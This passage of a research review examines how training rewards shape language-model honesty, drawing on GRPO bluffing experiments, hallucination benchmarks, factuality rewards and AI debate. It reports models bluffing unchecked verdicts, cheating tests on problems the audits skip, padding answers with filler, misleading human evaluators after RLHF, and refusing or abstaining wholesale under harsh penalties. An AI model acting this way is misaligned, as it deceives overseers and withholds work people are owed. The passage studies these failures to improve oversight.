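| Average pay for "no" with a list | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Pay for an unproved "yes" | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| *pr*/*b* | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Honesty at the start | 94% | 96.5% |
| Lowest honesty in each of three runs | 4–15% | 67–80% |
| Honesty after 160 steps | 20–47% | 78–82% |

Both versions started out almost completely honest. The weaker one shifted towards the unchecked "yes" and had only partly recovered when training ended, while the stronger one mostly kept giving the checked verdict. So a reward that is safe for one model can teach another to bluff. Skill may have mattered in a similar way for New York's heart surgeons, since a weak surgeon had more to gain than a strong one from avoiding the hardest cases.

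The extra training lasted 200 steps. Besides raising *p*, it probably made the model more confident in its answers on the "yes" puzzles, which matters for the early dip.

### A race between practice and bluffing

Honesty survived in some runs slightly below the break-even point. In that range, each round of training makes checked answers rarer, but it also gives the model practice at writing valid lists, because a checked answer earns a reward only if its list is valid. Honesty recovers if this practice, which is a form of care, raises *p* above *b*/*r* before substitution makes checked attempts too rare to learn from.

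To test this explanation, the researchers ran a control with random rewards. When the model said "no", it received *r* with a probability equal to its starting success rate, whether or not its list was valid. The average reward was the same at the start as in the original setup, but the model could not raise it by producing valid lists more often.

On the easier puzzles at a ratio of 0.95, honesty in the four runs with a checker fell as low as 6%, then recovered to 68–85%. In the four runs with random rewards, honesty ended at 1% or less. Across nine matched pairs of runs below the break-even point, honesty survived in five of the runs with a checker, collapsed in two and ended in between in the other two. It collapsed in all nine runs with random rewards.

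A higher success rate could also mean that the model had stopped attempting the puzzles it found hard, which would be withdrawal. To check, the researchers looked up how the original model had done on the same puzzles. At the end of the 0.95 runs, the models' lists were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from doing better on the same puzzles and 1 from attempting easier ones.

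Practice didn't help much, though. At a ratio of 0.80, every run with a checker still collapsed. At 0.93, one of two runs survived, and the two had looked alike for the first 30 steps. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race and used it to forecast the results of the runs on harder puzzles at 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation gave each run with a checker a 4 to 13% chance of surviving, and none of the three survived.

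### Why honesty falls before it rises

Just above the break-even point, honesty often drops at first. At a ratio of 1.25, Qwen2.5-Coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 26% after 10 steps and none after 30. The share then rose to 39% by step 100. Someone who stopped the run at step 30 would have concluded that this reward permanently taught the model to bluff.

The working programs cause the dip. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to say "correct" about every program. The break-even condition therefore starts out stricter:

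$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

Here *p̃* is the success rate, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts, and *κ* is the push from the working programs relative to the push from the buggy ones. At the start, *κ* was between 0.9 and 1 for both code models, so the reward for the checked verdict had to be about twice what *pr*/*b* > 1 suggests for honesty to rise from the first step. Once the model reliably calls working programs correct, all eight answers in each of their groups agree and the push from those programs fades.

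In one run, the researchers removed the working programs from training. The dip disappeared, and after 20 steps the model labeled every buggy program as buggy. By step 30, it also labeled every working program as buggy.

### Paying too much for bugs

A designer might raise the reward for counterexamples if a small one teaches a model to miss bugs. The next table shows both code models' verdicts on 337 buggy and 337 working programs that weren't in the training data. The results are from step 100, except for Phi at a ratio of 1.25, which trained for 200 steps.

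| *pr*/*b* | Coder, buggy programs right | Coder, working programs right | Coder, all programs | Phi, buggy programs right | Phi, working programs right | Phi, all programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 73% | 65% | 74% | 70% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% | 3% | 100% | 52% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% | 49% | 94% | 72% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 77% | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% | 87% | 52% | 70% |

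At a ratio of 3, both models found most of the bugs but called about half of the working programs buggy. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to the same spillover in reverse. They calculate from measurements on the models before reinforcement learning that the harm should begin at a ratio of about 2.2.

A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Suppose the model thinks a program has a probability *q* of being buggy. Saying "buggy" then gives an average reward of *q* × *pr* and saying "correct" gives *b*, so "buggy" is the better answer whenever *q* is above *b*/(*pr*). The model should therefore be 80% sure before it says "buggy" at a ratio of 1.25, 50% sure at 2, and 33% sure at 3. If there are equal numbers of buggy and working programs, a model that can't tell them apart would do best to call everything buggy at any ratio above 2. The reward therefore encourages some of the false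 alarms at a ratio of 3.

Even at a ratio of 2, training barely improved the models' verdicts overall. The coder went from about 73% correct to 77%, and sampling error could account for much of that gain. The safest conclusion is that a badly chosen reward harmed the models much more than a well-chosen one helped them.

### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that has stopped answering "no" may have lost the ability to tell the puzzles apart, or it may still have that ability but no longer show it in its answers. To find out which, the researchers used a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input. They fitted the probe to the model for the easier puzzles before reinforcement learning and then left it unchanged.

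In the ten collapsed versions of that model, the probe still gave a random "yes" puzzle a higher score than a random "no" puzzle 92 to 99% of the time. The distinction remained inside the models even though nearly all their answers were now "yes". This supports calling the behaviour bluffing, at least in the sense that the answers no longer match the information inside the model. It doesn't show an intention to deceive, and the researchers didn't run the same test on code.

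To catch bluffing models with such a probe, an overseer would need some puzzles with known answers to find a new cutoff, because training had also shifted the scores of the "no" puzzles upwards. At the original cutoff, the probe classed 55 to 98% of those puzzles as "yes". For the worst model its accuracy was 51%, hardly better than guessing.

### Generous, then cut

A more skilled model can stay honest at a lower *r*/*b*, so Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding checked answers generously at first. The designer trains the model with *r*/*b* above 1 until its success rate rises, then cuts *r* to the intended level once the new success rate times *r*/*b* is above 1. The check has to stay in place throughout.

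They first trained the model for the easier puzzles for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised its success rate from 0.77 to 0.87. They then cut the reward so that the ratio was 1.06 for the improved model; it would have been 0.95 for the original. Over the next 100 steps, honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. The unchecked "yes" returned after the cut, rose to about 8% of answers on the "no" puzzles, and then fell to 2%. The comparison of two models at *r*/*b* = 1.39 tests the same schedule on the harder puzzles, with the extra training as the generous phase.

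When the generous phase gave rewards at random, the model's success rate didn't rise. After the same cut, its honesty dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%, even though a checker graded its answers from the cut onward. So a generous start seems to help mainly by giving the model a reason to improve. The evidence is thin, with only one generously trained model per difficulty level, but the schedule takes little effort to try. It also resembles how people train apprentices, who often get easy credit for showing their working before anyone holds them to a tight budget.

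### A penalty that silenced the model

In the arithmetic task, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0 and a wrong answer scored −λ. The model got 70.1% of the training problems right when it answered, so answering and abstaining had the same average score at λ = 0.701/0.299, or 2.34.

| Penalty λ | Confidence needed to answer | Share of problems the model declined after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
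| 0.6 (a quarter of break-even) | 37% | 1% and 3% in two runs |
| 1.9 (0.8 times break-even) | 65% | 3% |
| 2.9 (1.25 times break-even) | 75% | 6% |
| 9.4 (four times break-even) | 90% | At least 99% in both runs |

At the highest penalty, the model declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. If it had a 95% chance of solving such a problem, answering was worth 0.95 − 0.05 × 9.4, or about 0.5 points. Training changed the model's willingness to answer on all problems together, and the average problem wasn't worth attempting, so the model lost answers that a rule applied to each problem separately would have kept. By the time its accuracy had risen to 77–80%, it had almost stopped answering.

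The run at 1.25 times break-even shows that withdrawal can be selective. That model's accuracy passed the required 75% within 40 steps, so it kept answering most problems. It declined 11% of the problems it had originally solved in five or fewer of eight attempts, and 1% of the others.

A designer can't predict what will happen from the size of the penalty alone. Mohamadi and colleagues' more accurate model still answered about two thirds of its problems at a penalty of 10, only slightly above its break-even point of about 8.

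### How far the experiment reaches

Bottman and Oblomkov used models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026 and trained them for at most 200 steps. They also deliberately built the gap into the reward. The results therefore show what can happen when training rewards unchecked claims, but not how often real training does so. They also left out a step of standard GRPO, which divides each score by the spread of scores in its group. They calculate that including it would let the model for the easier puzzles stay honest at a ratio as low as about 0.77, but they didn't train a model that way.

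The models also couldn't choose which programs to judge, so they could respond only by changing their verdicts. An agent that can choose its tasks might respond more strongly, because it could avoid buggy programs altogether.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have let AI agents choose among tasks with different audit rates. The closest, *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), let five commercial models choose what to report. After answering a question, a model rated how much each part of the question had influenced its answer. A verifier can test a rating by changing that part and seeing whether the answer changes, but it can test only some of the ratings. Under one audit rule, the verifier mostly tested the parts the model had rated as important.

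The score only subtracted points, and even a truthful rating lost some because the tests were noisy. For example, if changing a part alters the answer half the time and the verifier tries three changes, a truthful rating loses 0.083 points on average (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3). If the model rates every part at zero, the verifier tests nothing and the model loses nothing. This gave the model a reason to avoid being tested, similar to the reason Los Angeles officers had to stay in their cars.

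Zhang and colleagues showed the models a list of possible reports with the expected score of each. The models overwhelmingly chose to rate everything at zero under this rule, and to report truthfully when the verifier picked parts at random. However, the prompt told them to pick the highest score shown, so this mostly tests whether they can compare the listed scores. The models adapted much less when they had to work out the best report from a description of the audit rule.

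*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a training experiment that comes closer to the case of agents drifting towards unaudited work. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote 16 solutions to each programming problem and could cheat the basic check by supplying its own test function. A stricter check audited only the problems with the fewest passing solutions. When a caught cheat scored the same as an ordinary failure, cheating spread. The share of cheats that were on problems where at least 12 of the 16 solutions passed, which the audits tended to skip, rose from about half to over 80%.

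This resembles substitution, except that the model couldn't know in advance which problems the stricter check would cover. Cheating made more solutions pass, which was enough to take a problem out of the audit. Scoring a caught cheat −2.5 instead of 0.5, with the same method of choosing what to audit, cut cheating to 0.04% of solutions. But the model couldn't move to other problems, so this doesn't show that a harsh penalty is safe for an agent that can.

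Telling agents about an audit may also change their behavior less than training them under one. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), mentioning an auditor made agents built on DeepSeek and Qwen models think about detection much more often, but neither agent cheated less. The share of the DeepSeek agent's cheating episodes in which it considered detection rose from 18% to 53%.

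*Learning to Report Unsafe Tasks in a Multi-Agent Game* (2026) compares ways of dividing the same audit budget among learning agents, and finds that the division can affect how often they complete unsafe tasks. But it varies the audits between agents, not between tasks that one agent could pick.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) let 20 models choose tasks and then made them do the work. The models chose shorter tasks when the work was tedious, such as alphabetizing, than when it was creative, and more capable models had stronger preferences. So a model that picks a rarely audited task may prefer that kind of work rather than be avoiding the audit. To separate the two explanations, researchers could offer the same pair of tasks twice and swap their audit rates the second time.

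## Language models rewarded for factual accuracy

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can only raise a model's score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares this to an exam on which students bluff because a blank earns nothing. It argues that models keep hallucinating, or confidently stating falsehoods, partly because developers optimize them for such tests.

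Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, extended the argument and checked ten influential tests. Only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, but its marking scheme could give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of 10 and an answer with factual errors 5 or 6.

On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and declined the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

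Accuracy scores also discourage a simple way to reduce wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of questions to 14%, but its right answers also fell, from 49% to 42%, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the change.

Hallucinations first arise before a model's answers are scored, while it is learning to predict text in which some facts appear only once. Kalai and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. The incentive to guess may explain why later training doesn't remove these errors.

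### How often leading models guess

One measure of guessing is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either gets wrong or declines to answer. The scores that Kalai and colleagues collected in February 2026 imply the following rates on SimpleQA when the prompt didn't specify how errors or abstentions would be scored.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
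|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Newer models have since replaced all four, so these rates may no longer hold for the leading ones.

The rate also depends heavily on the test. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species of microbe and explicitly allowed them to reply "NA". The models made up an answer between 0.5% and 92% of the time. GPT-5 did so at most 2.5% of the time, far below its 86% on SimpleQA. An invented name is probably easier to recognize as unknown than a half-remembered fact, and permission to say "NA" may have helped too.

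### Stating a penalty and training with one

When Mohamadi and colleagues warned eleven models that errors would be penalized, the models still almost never abstained, even though they typically got more than 10% of questions wrong. A model that is right 90% of the time, gaining 1 point per correct answer and losing 25 per error, averages −1.6 points a question, so it would score higher by declining every question.

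Kalai and colleagues found that stating the scoring rules had more effect. They told the four models in the table how much credit they would earn for abstaining, and with one exception the models abstained more as the credit rose. The models still guessed too much. When the credit was high enough that a model should answer only if it was at least 75% sure, all four would have scored better by declining every question. The two studies used different models and different questions, and either could explain why their results differ.

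A penalty stated in the prompt is only part of the text that a model reads. To use it well, the model has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that with the confidence threshold, and abstain if the chance is too low, even though its training may rarely have rewarded abstaining. A penalty applied during training works without these steps. Because wrong answers earn less reward than abstentions, training makes the model more likely to abstain on the kinds of question it tends to get wrong.

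Mohamadi and colleagues also tried combining the two by training one model on mathematics problems with a penalty that varied at random between 0 and 10 and was stated in each prompt. The model's abstention rate differed by only 8 percentage points between the lowest and highest penalties, compared with 34 points for models that each trained on a single penalty. A model that always trained on the average penalty, 3.6, did slightly better than the model trained on varying penalties. The varying-penalty model therefore seems to have learned mostly a general level of caution, and only a little about how to adjust it.

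Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers can teach a model to decline hard questions more often than easy ones. On logic puzzles, a model trained with a penalty of 1 declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, and its wrong answers fell from 15% to below 2%. At a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps, but only 10% by step 300. At a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining every puzzle.

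Declining to answer does less harm if another model can take over. Mohamadi and colleagues sent each mathematics problem to their most cautious model first, then to less cautious ones until one of them answered. The chain got 90.0% of the problems right and 10.0% wrong, slightly better than the model trained without a penalty did on its own, and used an average of 1.6 models per problem.

### Giving credit for "I don't know"

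Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and varied the credit for abstaining. If the credit is *a* and the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns 2*p* − 1 on average, so it pays to answer when

$$p > \frac{1+a}{2}$$

Two small models, Granite and Qwen, were trained on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Before training, and without the option to abstain, Granite got 46.8% right and Qwen 67.5%.

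| Credit for abstaining | Confidence needed to answer | Granite: right / wrong / declined | Qwen: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

With the same credit of 0.3 for abstaining, Granite stopped answering but Qwen did not. At its original accuracy, Granite would average −0.06 by answering everything, so always abstaining would score higher even with a credit of zero. Qwen would average 0.35 by answering everything, slightly more than the 0.3 it would get by always abstaining. The arithmetic model in *Honesty Is a Race* stopped answering under a high penalty for much the same reason.

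Qwen's improvement at a credit of 0.3 came mostly from declining to answer. Per 100 questions, it gave about 22 fewer wrong answers and 20 fewer right ones. Declining 41 questions at random would have removed about 13 wrong answers and 28 right ones, so the model was somewhat better than chance at declining questions it would have answered wrongly. The test had only about 100 questions, so sampling error could shift any of these percentages by up to ten points.

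On open-ended mathematics, Granite almost never abstained before training, even when the prompt allowed it, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with a credit of −0.25, the model never abstained, but its right answers rose from about 50% to 66%.

To get Granite to abstain there, Jha and colleagues first trained it on medical examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning at a credit of −0.5, it declined to answer 39% of the mathematics problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong.

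### Scoring long answers claim by claim

An answer of several paragraphs is rarely entirely right or wrong, so automatic methods split it into claims and check each one. In VeriScore, which several recent studies use, a language model picks out the verifiable claims. The system searches the web for evidence on each, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. If the evidence supports *S* of the *T* claims, factual precision is *S*/*T*.

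Suppose a traveller asks a model about a small museum, and the model replies with ten claims. Six are basic facts, such as the museum's city, and each is 98% likely to be true. The other four are about opening hours, tickets and buses, and each is 70% likely to be true. The table shows three ways to raise the answer's precision.

| Version of the answer | Claims | True claims, on average | Precision | True claims about hours, tickets and buses |
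|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 8.7 | 87% | 2.8 |
| Without the four practical claims | 6 | 5.9 | 98% | 0 |
| With ten extra claims about the city, each 99% likely to be true | 20 | 18.6 | 93% | 2.8 |
| With half as many errors in the practical claims | 10 | 9.3 | 93% | 3.4 |

Only the last version gives the traveller better information about the visit, but padding the answer with facts about the city scores just as well, and deleting the practical claims scores better. Vague claims also help the score, because "open on most weekdays" is less likely to be wrong than "open from 10 to 4".

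In general, deleting a claim raises precision if the claim is less likely to be true than the average claim in the answer. The confidence needed to include a claim therefore rises as less certain claims are removed. Once only the basic claims remain, adding even a claim that is 97% likely to be true lowers the score. A fixed penalty per error avoids this problem because the confidence needed stays the same.

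Many evaluations therefore combine precision with a measure of how much information the answer contains. One common version divides the number of supported claims, *S*, by an expected number, *K*, caps the result at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of that value and precision. A model can still drop doubtful claims without penalty as long as *K* supported ones remain.

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models to label each step of their reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the final answer on the reliable steps. Qwen3-8B's combined score on five tests rose from 65.6 to 70.6. A version of the same model trained to abstain scored 30.2 because it lost so many useful claims.

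Much of the gain from Luo's method probably comes from deleting claims. To prepare the training data, the researchers had GPT-5 remove or tone down anything that came from unreliable steps, which raised precision from 67.8% to 79.8% in a sample of 1,000 answers. This form of withdrawal, in which the model leaves out individual claims, can help readers as long as it drops mostly false claims.

### Rewards for precision, detail and relevance

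Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used claim-by-claim checking as a reward for training Llama-3.1-8B. In an early experiment, a model asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" replied that Wildes was an immigration attorney, said that details of the attorney's work were not readily available, and went on to list many correct facts about immigration law. To prevent such answers, the researchers combined three rewards:

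$$\frac{S}{T+1} + a\log(1+S) + bJ$$

The first term rewards precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. In the third term, *J* is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *a* and *b* set how much detail and relevance count. The 1 in *T* + 1 prevents division by zero, but it also lowers the score of very short answers. An answer with a single true claim earns 0.5 from the first term, and one with fifty true claims earns 0.98.

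The table shows averages over six tests after training with different parts of the reward. For the last column, GPT-4o, a stronger model, compared each answer with the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
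| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

With the precision reward, the model made fewer unsupported claims and more supported ones, so its answers did not shrink to a few safe facts. However, GPT-4o preferred the original model's answers. When Chen and colleagues added the reward for detail, precision reached its highest value and GPT-4o's preference for the trained model's answers fell to its lowest. They found that the model had shifted towards safe claims by adding general statements that were true but had little to do with the question.

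Combining precision and relevance seems to have produced a real gain in accuracy. Unsupported claims fell by half, supported claims rose by almost a quarter, and GPT-4o slightly preferred the answers. However, no human checked the claims, and a model trained against an automatic checker may partly learn what that checker accepts.

A simpler method did lead the model to make fewer claims. Training it to imitate the most precise of ten sample answers to each question raised precision by 10.9 points but reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter.

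### True claims that don't answer the question

An October 2026 replication by Amatya, Setty and colleagues, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, had less encouraging results. They trained Llama-3.1-8B with five published methods, including Chen's, and compared them on the same tests. They found only two significant improvements over the untrained model, one of which was a small gain for Chen's method on biographies once irrelevant claims were removed.

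A method called FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but this was an artefact of the model making so few claims. FAITH had cut the average biography from 28 claims to 0.6. On more general requests, its answers averaged 0.1 claims, and its precision was 10% if answers with no claims scored zero and 78% if they were excluded.

Another method, KnowRL, gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so a model should answer only if it is more than two-thirds sure. The released version declines most SimpleQA questions. Its published score excludes refusals, so the score can rise just because the model declines more questions.

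Amatya and colleagues define filler as claims that are true but don't address the prompt. For every method that still wrote long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained filler. Removing it lowered precision by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and 11 to 15 on more general requests.

But training may not have caused the filler. When the researchers removed irrelevant claims, the untrained model lost about as much precision as the others, 7 points on biographies and 13 on general requests. They found that Chen's reward rises with the number of filler claims, which gives a model an incentive to add them. But they gave that method only a tenth of its published training, so the replication can't show what the full training would do. The amount of filler is also uncertain. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, they agreed with only 55% of the automatic filter's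 decisions to remove a claim.

Unlike work that nobody can check, such as the unchecked verdict that a program is correct, filler is easy to verify. A general fact about immigration law is safe to include because it is almost certainly true, so checking facts more thoroughly would not discourage it. Checking for relevance could, since a reader can usually see that the fact doesn't answer the question.

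### Copying the sources

Search assistants often write answers from passages they retrieve, and developers can reward them for the share of sentences that the passages support. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Copying Is Not Grounding* that copying a sentence is the easiest way to get it accepted. On one set of questions, sentences that Qwen3.5-9B wrote itself lacked support 3.7 times as often as sentences it copied.

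They trained the model on this reward alone and with two common defences, one that penalized drifting from its original behaviour and one that penalized copying. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the checker accepts when given only the question, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

| | Original model | Support reward alone | With a penalty for drifting | With a penalty for copying |
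|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences | 87% | 99% | 92% | 92% |
| Copied text | 39% | 73% | 39% | 12% |
| Words per answer | 74 | 14 | 60 | 37 |
| Empty sentences | 22% | 18% | 29% | 67% |
| Refusals | 6% | 0% | 15% | 65% |
| Exact match with reference answers | 46% | 28% | 42% | 20% |

All three rewards raised the share of supported sentences but made the answers worse by the last measure. With the reward alone, the model copied sentences instead of writing its own and wrote much less. With the penalty for drifting, copying stayed at its original level, but refusals more than doubled. With the penalty for copying, the model declined most questions and filled its remaining answers with empty sentences. It had learned to give replies that were hard to fault, as had the models that refuse harmless requests.

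Pham and colleagues then gave a sentence credit only if the passages supported it, the question alone didn't, and the model hadn't copied it. The usual training method rewards or penalizes all the sentences in an answer together, so a copied sentence benefits from the good ones around it. Their method instead compares each sentence with every other sentence the model wrote in response to the same question.

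They tested this on four models and five sets of questions, 20 combinations in all. The error rate in the models' own sentences fell in every combination, by a median of 38%, and the number of supported sentences the models wrote themselves rose by a median of 46%. Copying, empty sentences and refusals all fell. The number of unsupported sentences per answer also fell in 16 of the 20 combinations, so the lower error rate wasn't just the result of adding safe sentences.

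This is the best evidence here of a real gain in accuracy, partly because it doesn't depend only on automatic checkers. Human annotators who reviewed answers to 250 questions found that 24.8% of the trained model's sentences lacked support, compared with 33.2% of the original's. Two language models rated the trained model's whole answers about as good as the original's.

The method has a weakness on questions that the passages can't answer. Refusing earns no credit, so the trained models refused less often even on these questions, and one of the judges preferred the original model's refusals.

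## AI debate and arguments whose errors cannot be found

A web search can settle which city a museum is in, but not whether a long program works or a legal argument is sound. For such work, developers often train models on people's judgments of which answers look right. The model is not penalized for mistakes that people overlook, so training can make its mistakes harder to notice. AI debate is meant to prevent this by rewarding a second AI system for pointing out the first model's mistakes.

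### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the predictions become the reward. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects people's ability to spot mistakes. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to answer two-choice questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs.

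For the passages, the researchers tried one reward that predicted how people judge arguments about such passages and another that predicted which chatbot answers people prefer in general. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or three simple tests of their own.

35 experienced readers and 10 programming students judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program and earned more for judging correctly.

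| | Passages, reward based on similar judgments | Passages, reward based on general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | +18.3 points |

Training barely changed how often the models were right, but people caught fewer of their mistakes, which is close to concealment. In the first column, evaluators did worse than chance after training. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so harder questions can't explain the rise. The question-answering model had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence, and the programming model wrote less readable programs that passed the evaluators' tests despite being partly wrong.

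The evaluators might have done better with more time, and both models were small. But *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a stronger model trained on a weaker model's approval. The stronger model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell.

### An opponent who gains from finding errors

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AI agents against each other. The agents take turns making short statements about a question, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing the other's errors. Debate tries to raise the detection probability in the payoff formula by having an equally capable critic look for the agent's mistakes, so that false claims the judge would have missed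 become risky to make.

The judge in a debate doesn't have to understand the whole answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that submits a large change to a company's software. A second system objects that one function returns the wrong value. The first traces through the function, the second disputes a step that relies on a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company uses a different version of the library. The judge can quickly check which version the company uses without reading the rest of the code.

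This narrowing matters because the full argument may be too long for anybody to read or, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out, even for the AI system to write out. Suppose a conclusion rests on ten claims, each of those on ten more, and each of those on another ten, so that the conclusion fails if any of the 1,000 claims at the bottom is false. The debaters follow one path down, and the judge checks the claim at the end. If one claim is false and the opponent knows which, a liar loses every time, even though the judge checks only one of the 1,000 claims. If the opponent has to guess, the liar loses one debate in a thousand on average.

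### Errors that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often force the opponent to guess, which they called the obfuscated-arguments problem. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows which step is wrong.

Their simplest example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematical tests can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor. This is so hard that a widely used form of encryption relies on the difficulty. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would defeat debate, since a judge could learn to distrust it.

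An AI system might argue in 1,000 steps that a bridge design is safe, but get one step wrong. A rival system has seen enough similar designs fail to know that the conclusion is false, but it can't find the wrong step or turn its experience into an argument the judge can follow. Each step looks fine, but even if the judge were 99.9% sure of every step, and errors were independent, the chance that all 1,000 were right would be only 37%.

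The table compares this argument with a short false one, in which the rival finds the error 90% of the time, and with an honest 1,000-step argument for a safe bridge. The judge examines one step, always recognizes a wrong one, and rejects 1% of sound ones. The engineer receives a reward of 1 if the step passes and the penalty if it doesn't.

| | Short false argument | Long false argument | Long true argument |
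|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the judge rejects the step | 90% | 1.1% | 1% |
| Average payoff at a penalty of 1 | −0.80 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| At a penalty of 20 | −17.9 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| At a penalty of 100 | −90 | −0.11 | −0.01 |

A penalty for located errors gives a dishonest engineer a strong reason to replace short arguments with long ones, which is a form of substitution. A harsher penalty doesn't help, because it hurts the honest engineer almost as much. Only a penalty between about 90 and 99 would deter the long false argument while leaving the true one worth making, and a designer is unlikely to know the judge's error rate precisely enough to choose a penalty in that range.

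If the judge instead rejected any long argument that the rival insisted was flawed, a dishonest rival could defeat the honest engineer by insisting that the engineer's argument was flawed.

### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano found the problem in debates between people on physics questions about icebergs, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They had already dealt with several simpler tricks. Debaters evaded questions, so the researchers made them state their claims in a fixed format. Debaters also made ambiguous statements and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy for this ambiguity is to save a copy of the system when it makes a statement. The opponent can then question the copy, which has no record of the later debate.

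They found no such remedy for obfuscated arguments, and as far as they could tell, a debater could build such an argument for every physics question they studied. The dishonest debater looks for a claim that would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and that has about a 50% chance of being true even though that answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support the wrong answer easily.

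Honest arguments could look much the same. In two examples, the researchers had about 30 claims after laying out less than half of the argument. To side with the honest debater on a basic claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

This evidence comes from worked examples rather than a count of wins and losses. The tactic was less clearly useful in free-form debates, because dishonest debaters had easier tactics available. Still, Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. Many expert judgments meet neither condition. An expert with years of experience may have good reason to be 90% confident without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step. *An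 alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) treats obfuscated arguments as the main reason a debate might fail to reach the answer that a full examination would.

### Prover-estimator debate

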